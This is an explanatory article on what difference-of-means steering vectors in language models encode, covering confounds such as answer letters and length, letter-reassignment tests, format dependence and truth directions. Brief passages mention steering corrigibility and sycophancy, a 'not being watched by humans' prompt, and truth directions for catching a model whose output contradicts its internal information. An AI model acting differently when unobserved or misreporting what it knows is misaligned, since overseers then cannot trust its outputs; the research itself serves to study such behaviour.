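# What difference-of-means directions encode in language models

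## How a difference-of-means direction is made and what it can contain

A difference-of-means direction is a vector (a list of numbers) that researchers compute from a language model's internal activity to isolate a concept such as honesty, refusal or positive sentiment. They run the model on texts that show the concept and on others that lack it, average the internal activity over each set, and subtract one average from the other. Papers also call the result DiffMean, a mass-mean direction or, when the texts come in pairs, a CAA vector. Researchers then name the vector after the concept. They can use it to detect the concept in new text, or add it to the model's activity to push the output towards the concept. Some have added it and then asked the model whether it noticed anything. In all of these uses, researchers assume that the vector holds the concept and little else. The method doesn't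 guarantee this, because the subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets of texts, including unintended ones.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that begins as the token's embedding. Each layer reads from this vector, computes something and adds the result back in. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added, and each addition persists unless a later layer removes it. In GPT-2 XL, a fairly small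 model from 2019, the vector has 1,600 entries.

Since the layers work by addition, a researcher can add something too. Steering means adding a vector $v$, multiplied by a chosen strength $\beta$, to the residual stream $h$ while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \beta v$$

The later layers then process the altered stream as usual. In concept injection, the researcher steers with a concept's vector in the same way, but does so to ask the model whether it notices anything and, if so, what.

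Arithmetic on meanings is older than transformers. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reported that the vector for "King", minus "Man", plus "Woman", lands closest to "Queen". The standard test behind such analogies turned out to be flawed, as Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, showed, though they also found real regularities in several popular sets of word vectors. For image generators, White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, used a "smile vector": the mean over smiling faces minus the mean over the rest. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, brought subtraction to language models with a single pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", added the difference while the model continued "I hate you because", and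 got a declaration of love where the unsteered model had produced an insult. They called this activation addition. Contrastive activation addition, or CAA, came from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, who replaced the single pair with hundreds and averaged. (Later papers often cite the same work under the name Rimsky.)

### The recipe and its variants

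Before any averaging, the researcher has to choose the texts that show the concept, the texts to subtract (the contrast set), a layer, and a token position at which to record the activation. Write $D_+$ for the first set of texts, $D_-$ for the contrast set and $a(p)$ for the activation that text $p$ produces at that layer and position. Then

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} a(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} a(p)$$

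Making a difference-of-means direction requires no training, which is much of its appeal, but it involves choices that matter and that researchers make differently. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, recorded the activation at the answer letter, and tried every layer. The largest effects came around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, wanted vectors for habits such as backtracking in a chain of reasoning. They averaged over the tokens where the habit showed, plus the token just before, because they thought the turn towards backtracking happens there. They excluded early layers whose candidate vectors mostly reflected which tokens were present. They also rescaled every vector to the length of the mean activation at its layer, so that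 a given strength is roughly comparable across vectors. In the Llama 2 experiments, large multipliers degraded the text, which limits how strongly a vector can be applied in practice.

The contrast set comes in three common forms.

With *paired prompts*, every text in $D_+$ has a partner in $D_-$, and the researcher averages the differences within pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[a(x_n^+) - a(x_n^-)\right]$$

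*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that averaging the differences within equally weighted pairs gives the same vector as subtracting one group's mean from the other's. Pairing is a way of choosing texts so that whatever contributes equally to both members of a pair cancels exactly.

A second form compares the concept with its opposite, which is easy to confuse with comparing it with a neutral case. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compare "This film is wonderful" with "This film is awful" and then with "This film lasts two hours". Either comparison could yield a vector called "positive sentiment". Suppose that a model represents how favourable a sentence is (+1, −1 and 0 for the three sentences) and, separately, whether it passes judgement at all (1, 1 and 0). Subtracting the "awful" sentence from the "wonderful"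 one leaves a favourability difference of 2 and a judgement difference of 0. Subtracting the "two hours" sentence instead leaves 1 and 1, so the resulting vector reflects whether a sentence passes judgement as much as how favourable it is.

Many concepts, such as fantasy fiction, have no opposite, so the third form subtracts *the mean of many other things*: other concepts, general text, or the whole dataset. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) showed why this subtraction is needed in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*. Activations share a large offset from zero, and an average with nothing subtracted is mostly that offset. In GPT-2 XL, their raw averages for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories all had the same five closest tokens, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After they subtracted the mean of general text, fantasy gave "enchanted"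 and "mystical", and sports gave "victorious". Venhoff and colleagues subtracted the mean of the whole dataset, which gives the same direction as subtracting the mean of only the texts without the behaviour. If a share $s$ of the activations shows the behaviour, the resulting vector is $(1-s)$ times as long.

### What the subtraction keeps

To see what such a vector contains, one needs a picture of what an activation contains. The usual one comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature is some property of the input, such as "in French" or "about weddings". In a linear representation each feature $i$ has a direction $f_i$, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the amount of the feature present. With a common offset $b$ and a leftover noise term $\varepsilon$,

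$$a(p) = b + \sum_i x_i(p)\, f_i + \varepsilon(p)$$

Now average over each set and subtract. The offset is in both averages, so it drops out. Writing $\bar{x}_i^{+}$ and $\bar{x}_i^{-}$ for the mean amounts of feature $i$ in the two sets, and leaving the noise aside for a moment,

$$v = \sum_i \left(\bar{x}_i^{+} - \bar{x}_i^{-}\right) f_i$$

The difference-of-means vector is the sum of all feature directions, each weighted by how much the feature's average amount differs between the two sets of texts. The intended concept is just one term in this sum, weighted in the same way as the others. A confound is any other property whose average amount differs between the sets, and which therefore has a nonzero weight.

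Using more pairs reduces the noise in a difference-of-means direction, but it doesn't remove systematic differences between the two sets of texts. Jorgensen and colleagues model an activation as one feature of interest plus an offset plus noise. If the noise is independent from text to text and centred on zero, as they assume, it averages away by the law of large numbers. For example, if the two answers in a pair differ in length by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 units, a vector from one pair, like "Love" minus "Hate", has an accidental length component of around 2. The typical size falls to 0.2 with 100 pairs and 0.1 with 400, since it shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. But if honest answers are also 0.6 units longer on average, the length component settles at 0.6, and further pairs only make that estimate more precise.

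Panickssery and colleagues argue that varying only the answer option within a pair cancels out confounding variables. This does cancel out the wording of the question, because it is identical on both sides, but it can't cancel out anything that regularly accompanies the answer.

White's 2016 smile vector had this problem, and one can calculate the weights from the dataset's labels. Men made up about 35 per cent of the smiling faces and 48 per cent of the others, so "male" entered the smile vector with a weight of about −0.13, and subtracting the vector to remove a smile also made the face look more male. White fixed this by duplicating images until the sexes were balanced. "Mouth open" had a weight four times as large, about +0.52, because it applied to 75 per cent of smiling faces and 23 per cent of the rest. Whether that is a confound depends on what one wants from a smile vector, but White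 balanced it too, in order to control smiling and mouth opening separately. A blur vector also included brightness, apparently because the people who labelled the images tended to call dark ones blurry. This was harder to fix because there was no brightness label to balance on. White instead blurred ordinary images with a filter and took the difference between the means of the blurred and original images, which amounts to using matched pairs.

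*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which a model's mistakes fall mostly in a single answer class. A vector that contrasts successes with failures will then contain the direction for the class label, regardless of what it encodes about reasoning.

A small worked example gives a feel for the sizes. Take two features with perpendicular directions of length 1, honesty $f_H$ and answer length $f_L$. The honest texts exceed the dishonest ones by 1.0 in honesty and by 0.6 in length, and nothing else differs. Then

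$$v = 1.0\, f_H + 0.6\, f_L, \qquad \|v\| = \sqrt{1.0^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 1.17, \qquad \cos(v, f_H) = \frac{1.0}{1.17} \approx 0.86$$

The vector's cosine with honesty is 0.86, fairly close to the 1 that would mean it points exactly along honesty. But steering with it at strength 2 adds 1.2 units of length along with 2 units of honesty. It is also a worse detector than the cosine suggests. A text's score is its honesty plus 0.6 times its length, so a dishonest answer that is 2 units longer than an honest one scores higher, 1.2 to 1.0. Small confounds also add up. Twenty-five perpendicular ones, each with a weight of only 0.2, would together lower the cosine to 0.71.

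The derivation assumes that features are directions. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) reviews the evidence and judges the strong form of this assumption (all features, or nearly all) almost certainly false for transformers, but finds plenty of support for the weak form (some features, approximately). Where the assumption fails, the subtraction still returns a vector, but a list of feature weights no longer describes it well. Even where it holds, the weights can't always be recovered from the vector alone. A model can hold more features than its activations have dimensions, and then many different lists of weights produce the same $v$, so finding out what a particular vector contains takes experiments.

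### Three claims inside "encodes"

The statement that a direction encodes honesty may mean that honest and dishonest texts have different positions along it, that adding it makes the model more honest, or that the model itself relies on it to generate text. These claims require separate tests, and much confusion comes from asserting one of them after proving only another.

The easiest thing to show is that a direction separates two classes. One multiplies each activation by the vector entry by entry, adds up the products, and checks whether a threshold on the resulting score sorts new texts correctly. White's smile vector sorted faces with 87 per cent accuracy in one image model and 68 per cent in another. The natural alternative is a probe direction, the weight vector of a linear classifier trained to tell two classes of activations apart. Unlike a plain mean difference, it typically also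 takes into account how widely the activations spread in each direction. A successful probe shows that a classifier can find the information in the activations. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) warns that more complex probes may infer features that the network doesn't use, and simple probes can do so too.

Does separation at least predict steering? On average, yes. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found across several model families that simple separation statistics predict strongly how well CAA works, and Braun found the same pattern over 36 behaviours. Single cases break the rule in both directions:

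- In Llama 3.1 70B, *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compared directions for suppressing tool calls, all scaled to the same length. A probe separated its two classes perfectly, but steering with it left average tool use at 1.235, against 0.235 for the mean difference.
- In Llama 3.1 8B, *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) looked at which of two conflicting instructions the model follows. There the mean difference separated best and steered badly, with a success score of 0.156 and a side order of refusals and repetition. An average of several probe directions did much better, passing 0.65 in six of eight test conditions at its best strength.
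- *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a signal in a Gemma model for whether an earlier gain or loss was final or still only on paper. The signal generalised to new prompts, but steering along it did not reliably change the model's risky choices, and reversing the sign did not reverse the effect.

One kind of direction steers better in the tool-use results and the other in the conflicting-instruction results, so neither supports a general ranking. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the reverse case, in which directions make a model carry out a task that can't be decoded by applying the model's own output layer to its intermediate activations. A trained probe might still decode the task.

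Steering experiments need a control, because any large enough push disturbs a model. The standard control is a matched random vector, which has the same norm as the vector under test. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies a direction for the language a model writes in, draws such vectors uniformly from all directions. In its 2,048-dimensional space, they are nearly perpendicular to the tested direction, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. If the concept vector changes behaviour and the random one doesn't, the direction matters, but the comparison doesn't show which part of it matters. In the honesty example, a random vector would contain almost no honesty and almost no length, so a larger effect from the concept vector would be equally good evidence that either one was responsible.

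The remaining claim is that the model uses the direction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's 2023 criterion that the system must use the information an activation carries about a property to perform the task at hand. Turner and colleagues took successful steering as evidence that models use feature-related information, with the qualification that it establishes causality only in the contexts examined. Steering alone is weak support for a stronger claim, since a model can respond to a change in its activations that never occurs in normal operation.

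A closer test removes the direction and looks for damage. With $d$ the direction scaled to length 1 and $\mu$ the mean activation, *Steering the Language Axis* computes

$$h' = h - \left[(h - \mu)\cdot d\right] d$$

which resets the activation's coordinate along $d$ to its average and leaves everything perpendicular to $d$ alone. If the model then fails at something it could do before, it needed something in that coordinate. With an impure vector, the "something" may again be the confound.

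### Entangled, context-dependent and polysemantic directions

One way a direction can fall short of its name is entanglement, where the intended concept and at least one other property change together along it. The honesty vector above is entangled because of its texts, and better texts would fix it. Entanglement can also come from the model itself. Braun notes that if the directions for two features are not perpendicular, moving along one also changes the other. Balancing the texts can't fix this. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) gives a medical example in which about 88 per cent of the contrast behind a failure direction was shared with computation the model needed for the task. Erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

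Overlap of this kind also makes cosines harder to interpret. If the honesty and length directions have a cosine of 0.3 with each other and the weights stay at 1.0 and 0.6, the vector's cosine with honesty rises from 0.86 to 0.90, even though the texts are just as confounded as before.

A direction is context-dependent if what it detects or causes changes with the prompt format, token position, layer or task. Turner and colleagues hypothesised that a love–hate direction stays roughly the same across a broad class of inputs. Braun, however, found that seven kinds of training prompt gave vectors that pointed in different directions for the same behaviour but steered about equally well overall. A vector's success in one prompt format is therefore weak evidence that it is the only direction for its concept.

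A polysemantic direction responds to, or causes, several unrelated things. The term first described single neurons. Elhage and colleagues proposed an explanation in their superposition paper. If a network packs more features into its activations than they have dimensions, the features must overlap, so activity in one feature looks like slight activity in many others. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to separate these features. An SAE is a small network that learns, without labels, a large set of directions, called SAE features, such that each activation can be rebuilt from a few of them with non-negative weights. Researchers name an SAE feature after it is learned, by looking at the texts on which it is active, whereas they name a difference-of-means direction before computing it.

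## Vectors from multiple-choice questions: behaviour or answer letter

Contrastive activation addition takes its paired prompts from multiple-choice questions. For example, Panickssery and colleagues asked the model whether it consents to being changed so that it speaks in more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. They turned this question into two prompts, identical except that one ends with the letter A and the other with B. A is the answer that matches corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct or change the model, so the activation at A goes into $D_+$ and the activation at B into $D_-$. They did this with 290 to 1,000 questions per behaviour and made vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

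The answer letter is a reasonable place to look for a behaviour such as corrigibility, because by then the model has processed the whole question and the letter identifies one of the two options. When the researchers let Llama 2 continue after the letter, it typically justified the option that the letter stood for, even where it would normally have disagreed. So the activation contains information about both the option's content and the letter itself. When plotted along the two directions in which they varied most, the activations always grouped by letter. They grouped by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers, and for refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model this happened abruptly, at layer 10.

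### What randomising the letters cancels

If the matching answer were always A, the vector would contain the whole difference between A and B as well as the behaviour. Count the letter as +1 for A and −1 for B, and let $q$ be the share of questions in which A is the matching answer. The average letter is $2q-1$ in $D_+$ and $1-2q$ in $D_-$, so the letter enters the vector with a weight of

$$(2q-1) - (1-2q) = 4q - 2$$

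This is 2 when A always matches, 0.4 when A matches 60 per cent of the time, and zero when the split is even. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomised the letters to avoid getting a vector for the token "A" against the token "B". They also balanced "Yes" and "No" in datasets where those were the options.

They then ran the broadest test of such vectors up to that time, using 40 datasets and two main models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Most of the datasets came from a collection in which a language model had written 1,000 questions per topic. For each question, they took the logit (the model's raw score for a token) of the answer that matches the behaviour and subtracted the logit of the other answer. They varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to this difference. The slope is their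 measure of steerability, and a negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour.

Earlier work had mostly reported averages, which suggested that steering worked. In Llama 2 13B, for example, Panickssery and colleagues raised the mean probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83 by adding the corrigibility vector and lowered it to 0.45 by subtracting it. Sycophancy was an exception, falling slightly from 0.63 whether they added or subtracted the vector. Tan and colleagues looked at individual questions and found that steering often had the opposite of the intended effect. In several datasets, this happened on almost half of the questions. Some of these datasets had two separate clusters of questions, and steering moved one cluster in the wrong direction.

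The answer format was part of the explanation. In a corrigibility dataset, steering worked better when the matching answer was B, and in a dataset about whether the model knows it is a language model, it worked better when the answer was A. "Yes" was generally easier to steer towards than "No". The slope measures how the answer changes under steering, regardless of where it started, so these differences are distinct from models' familiar tendency to favour one letter.

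Averaging can conceal such a bias. Suppose that one unit of steering raises the matching answer by $s$ because of its content, and also raises A over B by $b$. The slope is then $s+b$ on questions where A matches and $s-b$ where B matches. On a balanced test set, $b$ cancels and the average slope is $s$. But if $b$ is larger than $s$, steering has the opposite of its intended effect on the half of the questions where B matches. That would produce the two clusters, although in many of the datasets the letters and the Yes/No wording left most of the variation unexplained.

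It is less clear why $b$ exists at all, since balancing has set the letter's weight in the vector to zero. One possibility is that the model's direction for the behaviour overlaps with a direction that later layers use to choose a letter. Tan and colleagues didn't establish the cause, but they concluded that balancing the data cannot remove the bias, because their data was already balanced.

They also tested vectors under changed prompts, such as adding "You believe you are not being watched by humans" before the question. Datasets whose vectors steered well without such an addition tended to steer well with it, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Transfer was better between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly, which is a problem for steering a model towards something it doesn't normally do. Steerability also correlated at 0.77 between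 the two models, despite their different sizes and training, so it seems to depend mostly on the dataset.

### Predicting which vectors work

If the dataset matters that much, its activations might show in advance whether a vector will work, which fits the link between separation and steering noted earlier. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* measured that link on 38 multiple-choice datasets and six models. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the squared length of the vector with the spread of the activations inside each set:

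$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Each trace $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances of one set's activations over all dimensions. The ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76 overall, and at 0.74 after the researchers removed differences between datasets or between layers. A measure of how well individual pairs line up with the vector predicted steerability almost as well. More complex geometric measures did worse, and the effective number of dimensions that the differences occupy was a poor predictor.

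Braun found a similar pattern in how well pairs aligned in Llama 2 7B Chat. In the six most steerable of 36 datasets, the difference within each pair pointed roughly along the vector, while in the six least steerable, the differences scattered and some were perpendicular to it. A shortage of questions doesn't seem to be the main problem, because in most datasets a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500.

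These statistics take little compute and are probably useful for discarding vectors that are unlikely to work, but they can't distinguish a behaviour from a confound. If the matching answer in a dataset were always A, the two sets of activations would sit far apart, the differences within pairs would all point the same way, and the vector would steer very well on new questions with the same arrangement. The signal-to-noise ratio and the steerability score would both be high, but the vector might still encode little except the letter. Testing for this requires changing the letters after making the vector.

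### Freezing the vector and reassigning the letters

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*. Their main dataset was NormBank, which labels behaviours in a setting as taboo, normal or expected. The label depends on the details, so cooking food on a boat is taboo for the engineer but expected for the chef. Their prompt contains such a scenario, a request to classify it, the options "A. taboo", "B. normal" and "C. expected" with short explanations, and a final "Answer:".

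They recorded the activation at the end of this prompt, before any answer letter. To get a taboo-to-expected vector, they subtracted the average activation for taboo cases from the average for expected cases, with the setting and the behaviour the same within each pair. They also made taboo-to-normal and normal-to-expected vectors, each from up to 2,048 pairs. The vector can still encode the answer letter, because the model is about to answer, and the right answer is C in every expected case and A in every taboo case.

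The four models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers fixed the vector, the layer (about three quarters of the way through), the position and the strength before testing. They then tested each vector on up to 512 new pairs, showing the model each pair with all six assignments of the three labels to the three letters.

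Two numbers summarise each test. Take the taboo-to-expected vector as an example. The letter effect is how much steering raises C relative to A, whatever those letters now stand for. The meaning effect is how much steering raises the letter that now stands for "expected" relative to the letter that now stands for "taboo". Both are changes in log-likelihood, from which the researchers subtracted the effect of matched random vectors. With the original letters the two are the same by definition. The averages over the models and vectors were:

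| A, B and C at test | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---:|---:|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

In every row with new letters, the letter effect is clearly larger. Someone who tested only with the original letters would have seen 4.63 and might well have concluded that the vector encodes social expectation.

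The negative numbers don't mean that the vectors encode the opposite of their label, because a vector that encoded only the answer letter would produce them too. Suppose the taboo-to-expected vector only raised C by half a unit and lowered A by half a unit. When A, B and C stand for normal, expected and taboo, "expected" is now B, which hasn't moved, and "taboo" is C, which has gone up by half a unit. The meaning effect is then −0.5, against a letter effect of 1. The same calculation gives the same result for the other two vectors, so a pure letter vector with a letter effect of 3.07 would have a meaning effect of about −1.5. The observed −0.97 is closer to zero, which suggests that the vectors also encode some meaning.

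By the same reasoning, a pure letter vector has an average meaning effect of zero when only two labels trade places. Solving for a letter part and a meaning part in each of the five reassigned rows, then averaging, gives about 3.6 for the letter and 1.0 for the meaning. Their sum matches the 4.63 in the first row. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the uninvolved letter is unaffected and that the three vectors are equally strong.

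A was also always the first option, so the vectors might have encoded the option's position instead of its letter. Gao and colleagues therefore varied the order of the rows separately from the letters, and replaced A/B/C with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3, which made 108 conditions per vector. The letter mattered more than the position in all four models. The letter effect carried over to the new symbols but was weaker. In Mistral, it was 4.68 with A/B/C, 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with numbers. Most of the effect was therefore specific to the original letters, and a smaller part depended on the symbol's place in its series (C, Z and 3 are all third, for example). Across this larger set of conditions, the letter effect exceeded the meaning effect in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but in Qwen the meaning effect was larger, at 2.20 against 1.55.

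The letter effect was still larger than the meaning effect when the researchers kept only the pairs that a model had classified correctly under all six assignments. This check matters because the models got only 47 to 51 per cent right on average, where guessing would give 33, so trouble with the reassigned letters could have explained the result.

### The part of the vector that moves the letters

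To find out which part of the vector was responsible, Gao and colleagues worked out which changes to an activation alter the choice of letter. For a given prompt, the gradient of the logit difference between C and A is the direction in which a small nudge raises C over A fastest. They collected these gradients for each pair of letters over many training prompts, and found between 4 and 16 dimensions, depending on the model, that captured over 90 per cent of them. A vector then splits into a part $v_\parallel$ inside these dimensions and a perpendicular remainder $v_\perp$, whose squared lengths add up:

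$$v = v_\parallel + v_\perp, \qquad \|v\|^2 = \|v_\parallel\|^2 + \|v_\perp\|^2$$

The part inside held only 15.4 per cent of the squared length, so it was about 39 per cent as long as the full vector. Steering with this part alone kept 96.3 per cent of the letter effect. Steering with the remainder, which held 84.6 per cent of the squared length, kept 1.0 per cent of the effect, and scaling the remainder up to the length of the full vector made hardly any difference.

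Some of this split follows from the construction. For a small push, the change in a logit difference is the dot product of the gradient and the vector, so any component perpendicular to the gradients can't change that difference. The models also answer with letters in the tests of meaning, so the meaning effect has to pass through the same dimensions. The remainder could therefore still contain a good deal about social norms, even though it has no effect on the letters.

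The experiment does show that the split holds at the strength actually used, and for letters that have changed their meaning. It also shows that lying in those dimensions isn't enough to produce the letter effect. Random vectors confined to them disturbed the answers about as much overall, but had a letter effect of 0.009 on a probability scale, against 0.207 for the real component. A component can also have a low cosine with the full vector and still produce most of its effect. Here the cosine between the full vector and its letter-moving part was only about 0.39, but that part produced nearly all of the vector's effect in this test.

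The letter effect also depended on where the vector was taken from. With vectors rescaled to the same length, it was 0.065 halfway through the layers, smaller than the meaning effect, and 0.215 at three quarters of the depth, much larger than the meaning effect. Taking the activation at the end of the scenario, before the question and the options, cut the letter effect from 0.218 to 0.004. The meaning effect also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007, so this did not produce a useful vector for the norm.

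### When the meaning wins

The main limit on the NormBank result is that the vectors came from prompts with a fixed assignment of letters. Gao and colleagues initially left out the precaution that Tan and colleagues had taken, then tested its effect. They made a vector under each of the six assignments, averaged them, and rescaled the average to the original length. Over the 108 conditions, the pooled letter effect had exceeded the meaning effect by 0.58, but with the balanced vectors the meaning effect was larger by 0.96. The meaning effect became the larger one in Llama and Gemma, and the letter effect remained slightly larger only in Mistral.

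On the usual test, with the original letters, the balanced vectors had an effect of 1.26, compared with 4.62 for the unbalanced ones. But when the models had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected", balancing raised the effect from 2.85 to 3.91. A researcher who picked the vector with the highest multiple-choice score would have picked the one that encoded the answer letter. The test used the same six assignments that had gone into the balanced vectors, so it doesn't show how well they would work with a very different answer format.

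Other datasets gave a mixed picture even without balancing:

- On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the letter effect was larger on average under all five new assignments. Qwen went the other way under all five. Skill at the task doesn't obviously explain this, because Gemma was also fairly accurate and had the strongest preference for the letter.
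- On Social Chemistry 101, where the model labels actions as bad, ok or good, the meaning effect was larger under all five. The researchers had used middle layers for three of the four models here, a different strength and less closely matched pairs. Since the letter effect was weak halfway through the layers on NormBank, the choice of layer may account for some of the difference.

Gao and colleagues rebuilt the vectors that Panickssery and colleagues had published for hallucination and refusal in Llama 2, then swapped the letters of the two answers. These vectors also worked after the swap, with 0.94 to 1.10 times their original effect, so they moved the model towards the content of an answer regardless of its letter. The NormBank result is therefore no reason to dismiss every vector made from multiple-choice questions, but it shows that a high score in one arrangement can come mostly from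 the letter and that a simple extra test is needed to find out.

A vector that passes this test may still fail on questions without answer options. The researchers also gave the Llama 2 models open questions and had three other language models rate the 918 answers from 0 to 10. People scored 180 of the answers and agreed closely with these ratings. The hallucination vector raised hallucination by 1.60 points, in line with its multiple-choice result. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice questions but changed refusal in open answers by −0.13, with an interval that includes zero. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice score but raised sycophancy in open answers by 1.11 points.

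Panickssery and colleagues had already found a similar refusal result in the 7-billion-parameter model. The open-ended refusal score was 4.62 both without steering and with the vector added at strength 1, while the multiple-choice refusal score rose from 0.74 to 0.89. So even a vector that tracks the content of the answers may only change which of two written options the model selects.

### Changing the question format and the language

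Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested context dependence with a different kind of vector. Their prompts show a task by example, such as "hot → cold, big → small", and leave the model to continue the pattern. They used seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and plurals, and put each into three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

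Their vectors are sums of the outputs of a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between token positions. They chose the heads in two ways:

- For *function vectors*, they scrambled the examples in a prompt so that the pattern no longer held. They then inserted one head's average output from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. The heads with the largest effect went into the vector.
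- For *concept vectors*, they compared each head's outputs over all the prompts. They kept the heads whose outputs were most alike when two prompts shared a relation, whatever the format.

The two methods selected almost entirely different heads. In Llama 3.1 70B, the top 50 of each had a single head in common.

Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. When both came from the same type of format, they were nearly identical, with a mean cosine of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B. The corresponding mean for concept vectors, which grouped mainly by relation, was 0.55.

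The effect on the output is easiest to see in one example. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonyms with translations into French, ending in the word "salty". Unsteered, the model favoured the start of the French translation, with a probability of 49 per cent, and gave "sweet" 2 per cent. They then added antonym vectors made from each format:

| Format the vector came from | Function vector: largest increase | Concept vector: largest increase |
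|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions, French | "su", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice, English | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

"Su" is the start of a French word for sweet, and answers in the multiple-choice prompts began with an opening bracket. The function vector for "antonym" therefore contained the language or the answer format as well as the relation. Across relations and models, function vectors usually had the stronger effect when the formats matched, but concept vectors lost less of their effect when the formats differed. Concept vectors barely worked unless the relation was already present in the prompt, so they could strengthen it against a competing relation but could not introduce it.

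These findings apply only partly to difference-of-means directions. Opiełka and colleagues averaged the head outputs for one relation in one format, without subtracting a contrast set. The vector therefore kept whatever all multiple-choice prompts have in common, much as a raw average of activations keeps the shared offset. Subtracting the mean over other relations in the same format should cancel some of it. It would not cancel changes the format makes to the relation itself, such as whether the model prepares an English or a French antonym.

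## Truth directions compared with trained probes

A researcher can reassign answer letters to test whether a vector still works, but truth is harder to separate from the properties that usually accompany it. A true statement is usually also likely, widely believed, and what a model says when asked a plain question. Researchers have still looked for a "truth direction", partly in the hope of catching a model whose output contradicts the information in its activations. This search is also useful for comparing the mean difference with a trained probe, since both can use the same labelled statements.

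In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used templates to write true and false statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", with each dataset covering one topic. They made more datasets by inserting "not" or by joining two statements with "and" or "or". They then looked for where Llama 2 might represent whether a statement was true. They ran a prompt containing the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Replacing activations at the end of the statement moved the model's output towards "TRUE", so they recorded activations at the full stop.

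Directions from one topic often separated true from false statements on another. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, directions from number comparisons (both "larger than" and "smaller than") sorted the Spanish translations with over 95 per cent accuracy. Mean differences worked about as well as the weights of a logistic regression, the usual kind of linear probe. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the mean difference did worse.

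The two differed more in the causal test. Marks and Tegmark showed the model some Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, then an unlabelled one. They added the direction to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how far the model's answer moved. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled a false statement TRUE as confidently as a real true one, or the reverse. Each cell gives false-to-true first, then true-to-false:

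| Texts behind the direction | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, mean difference | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, mean difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
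| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference did better in all ten comparisons, mostly by wide margins. In the larger model, it did better in seven of ten, several of them by very small margins.

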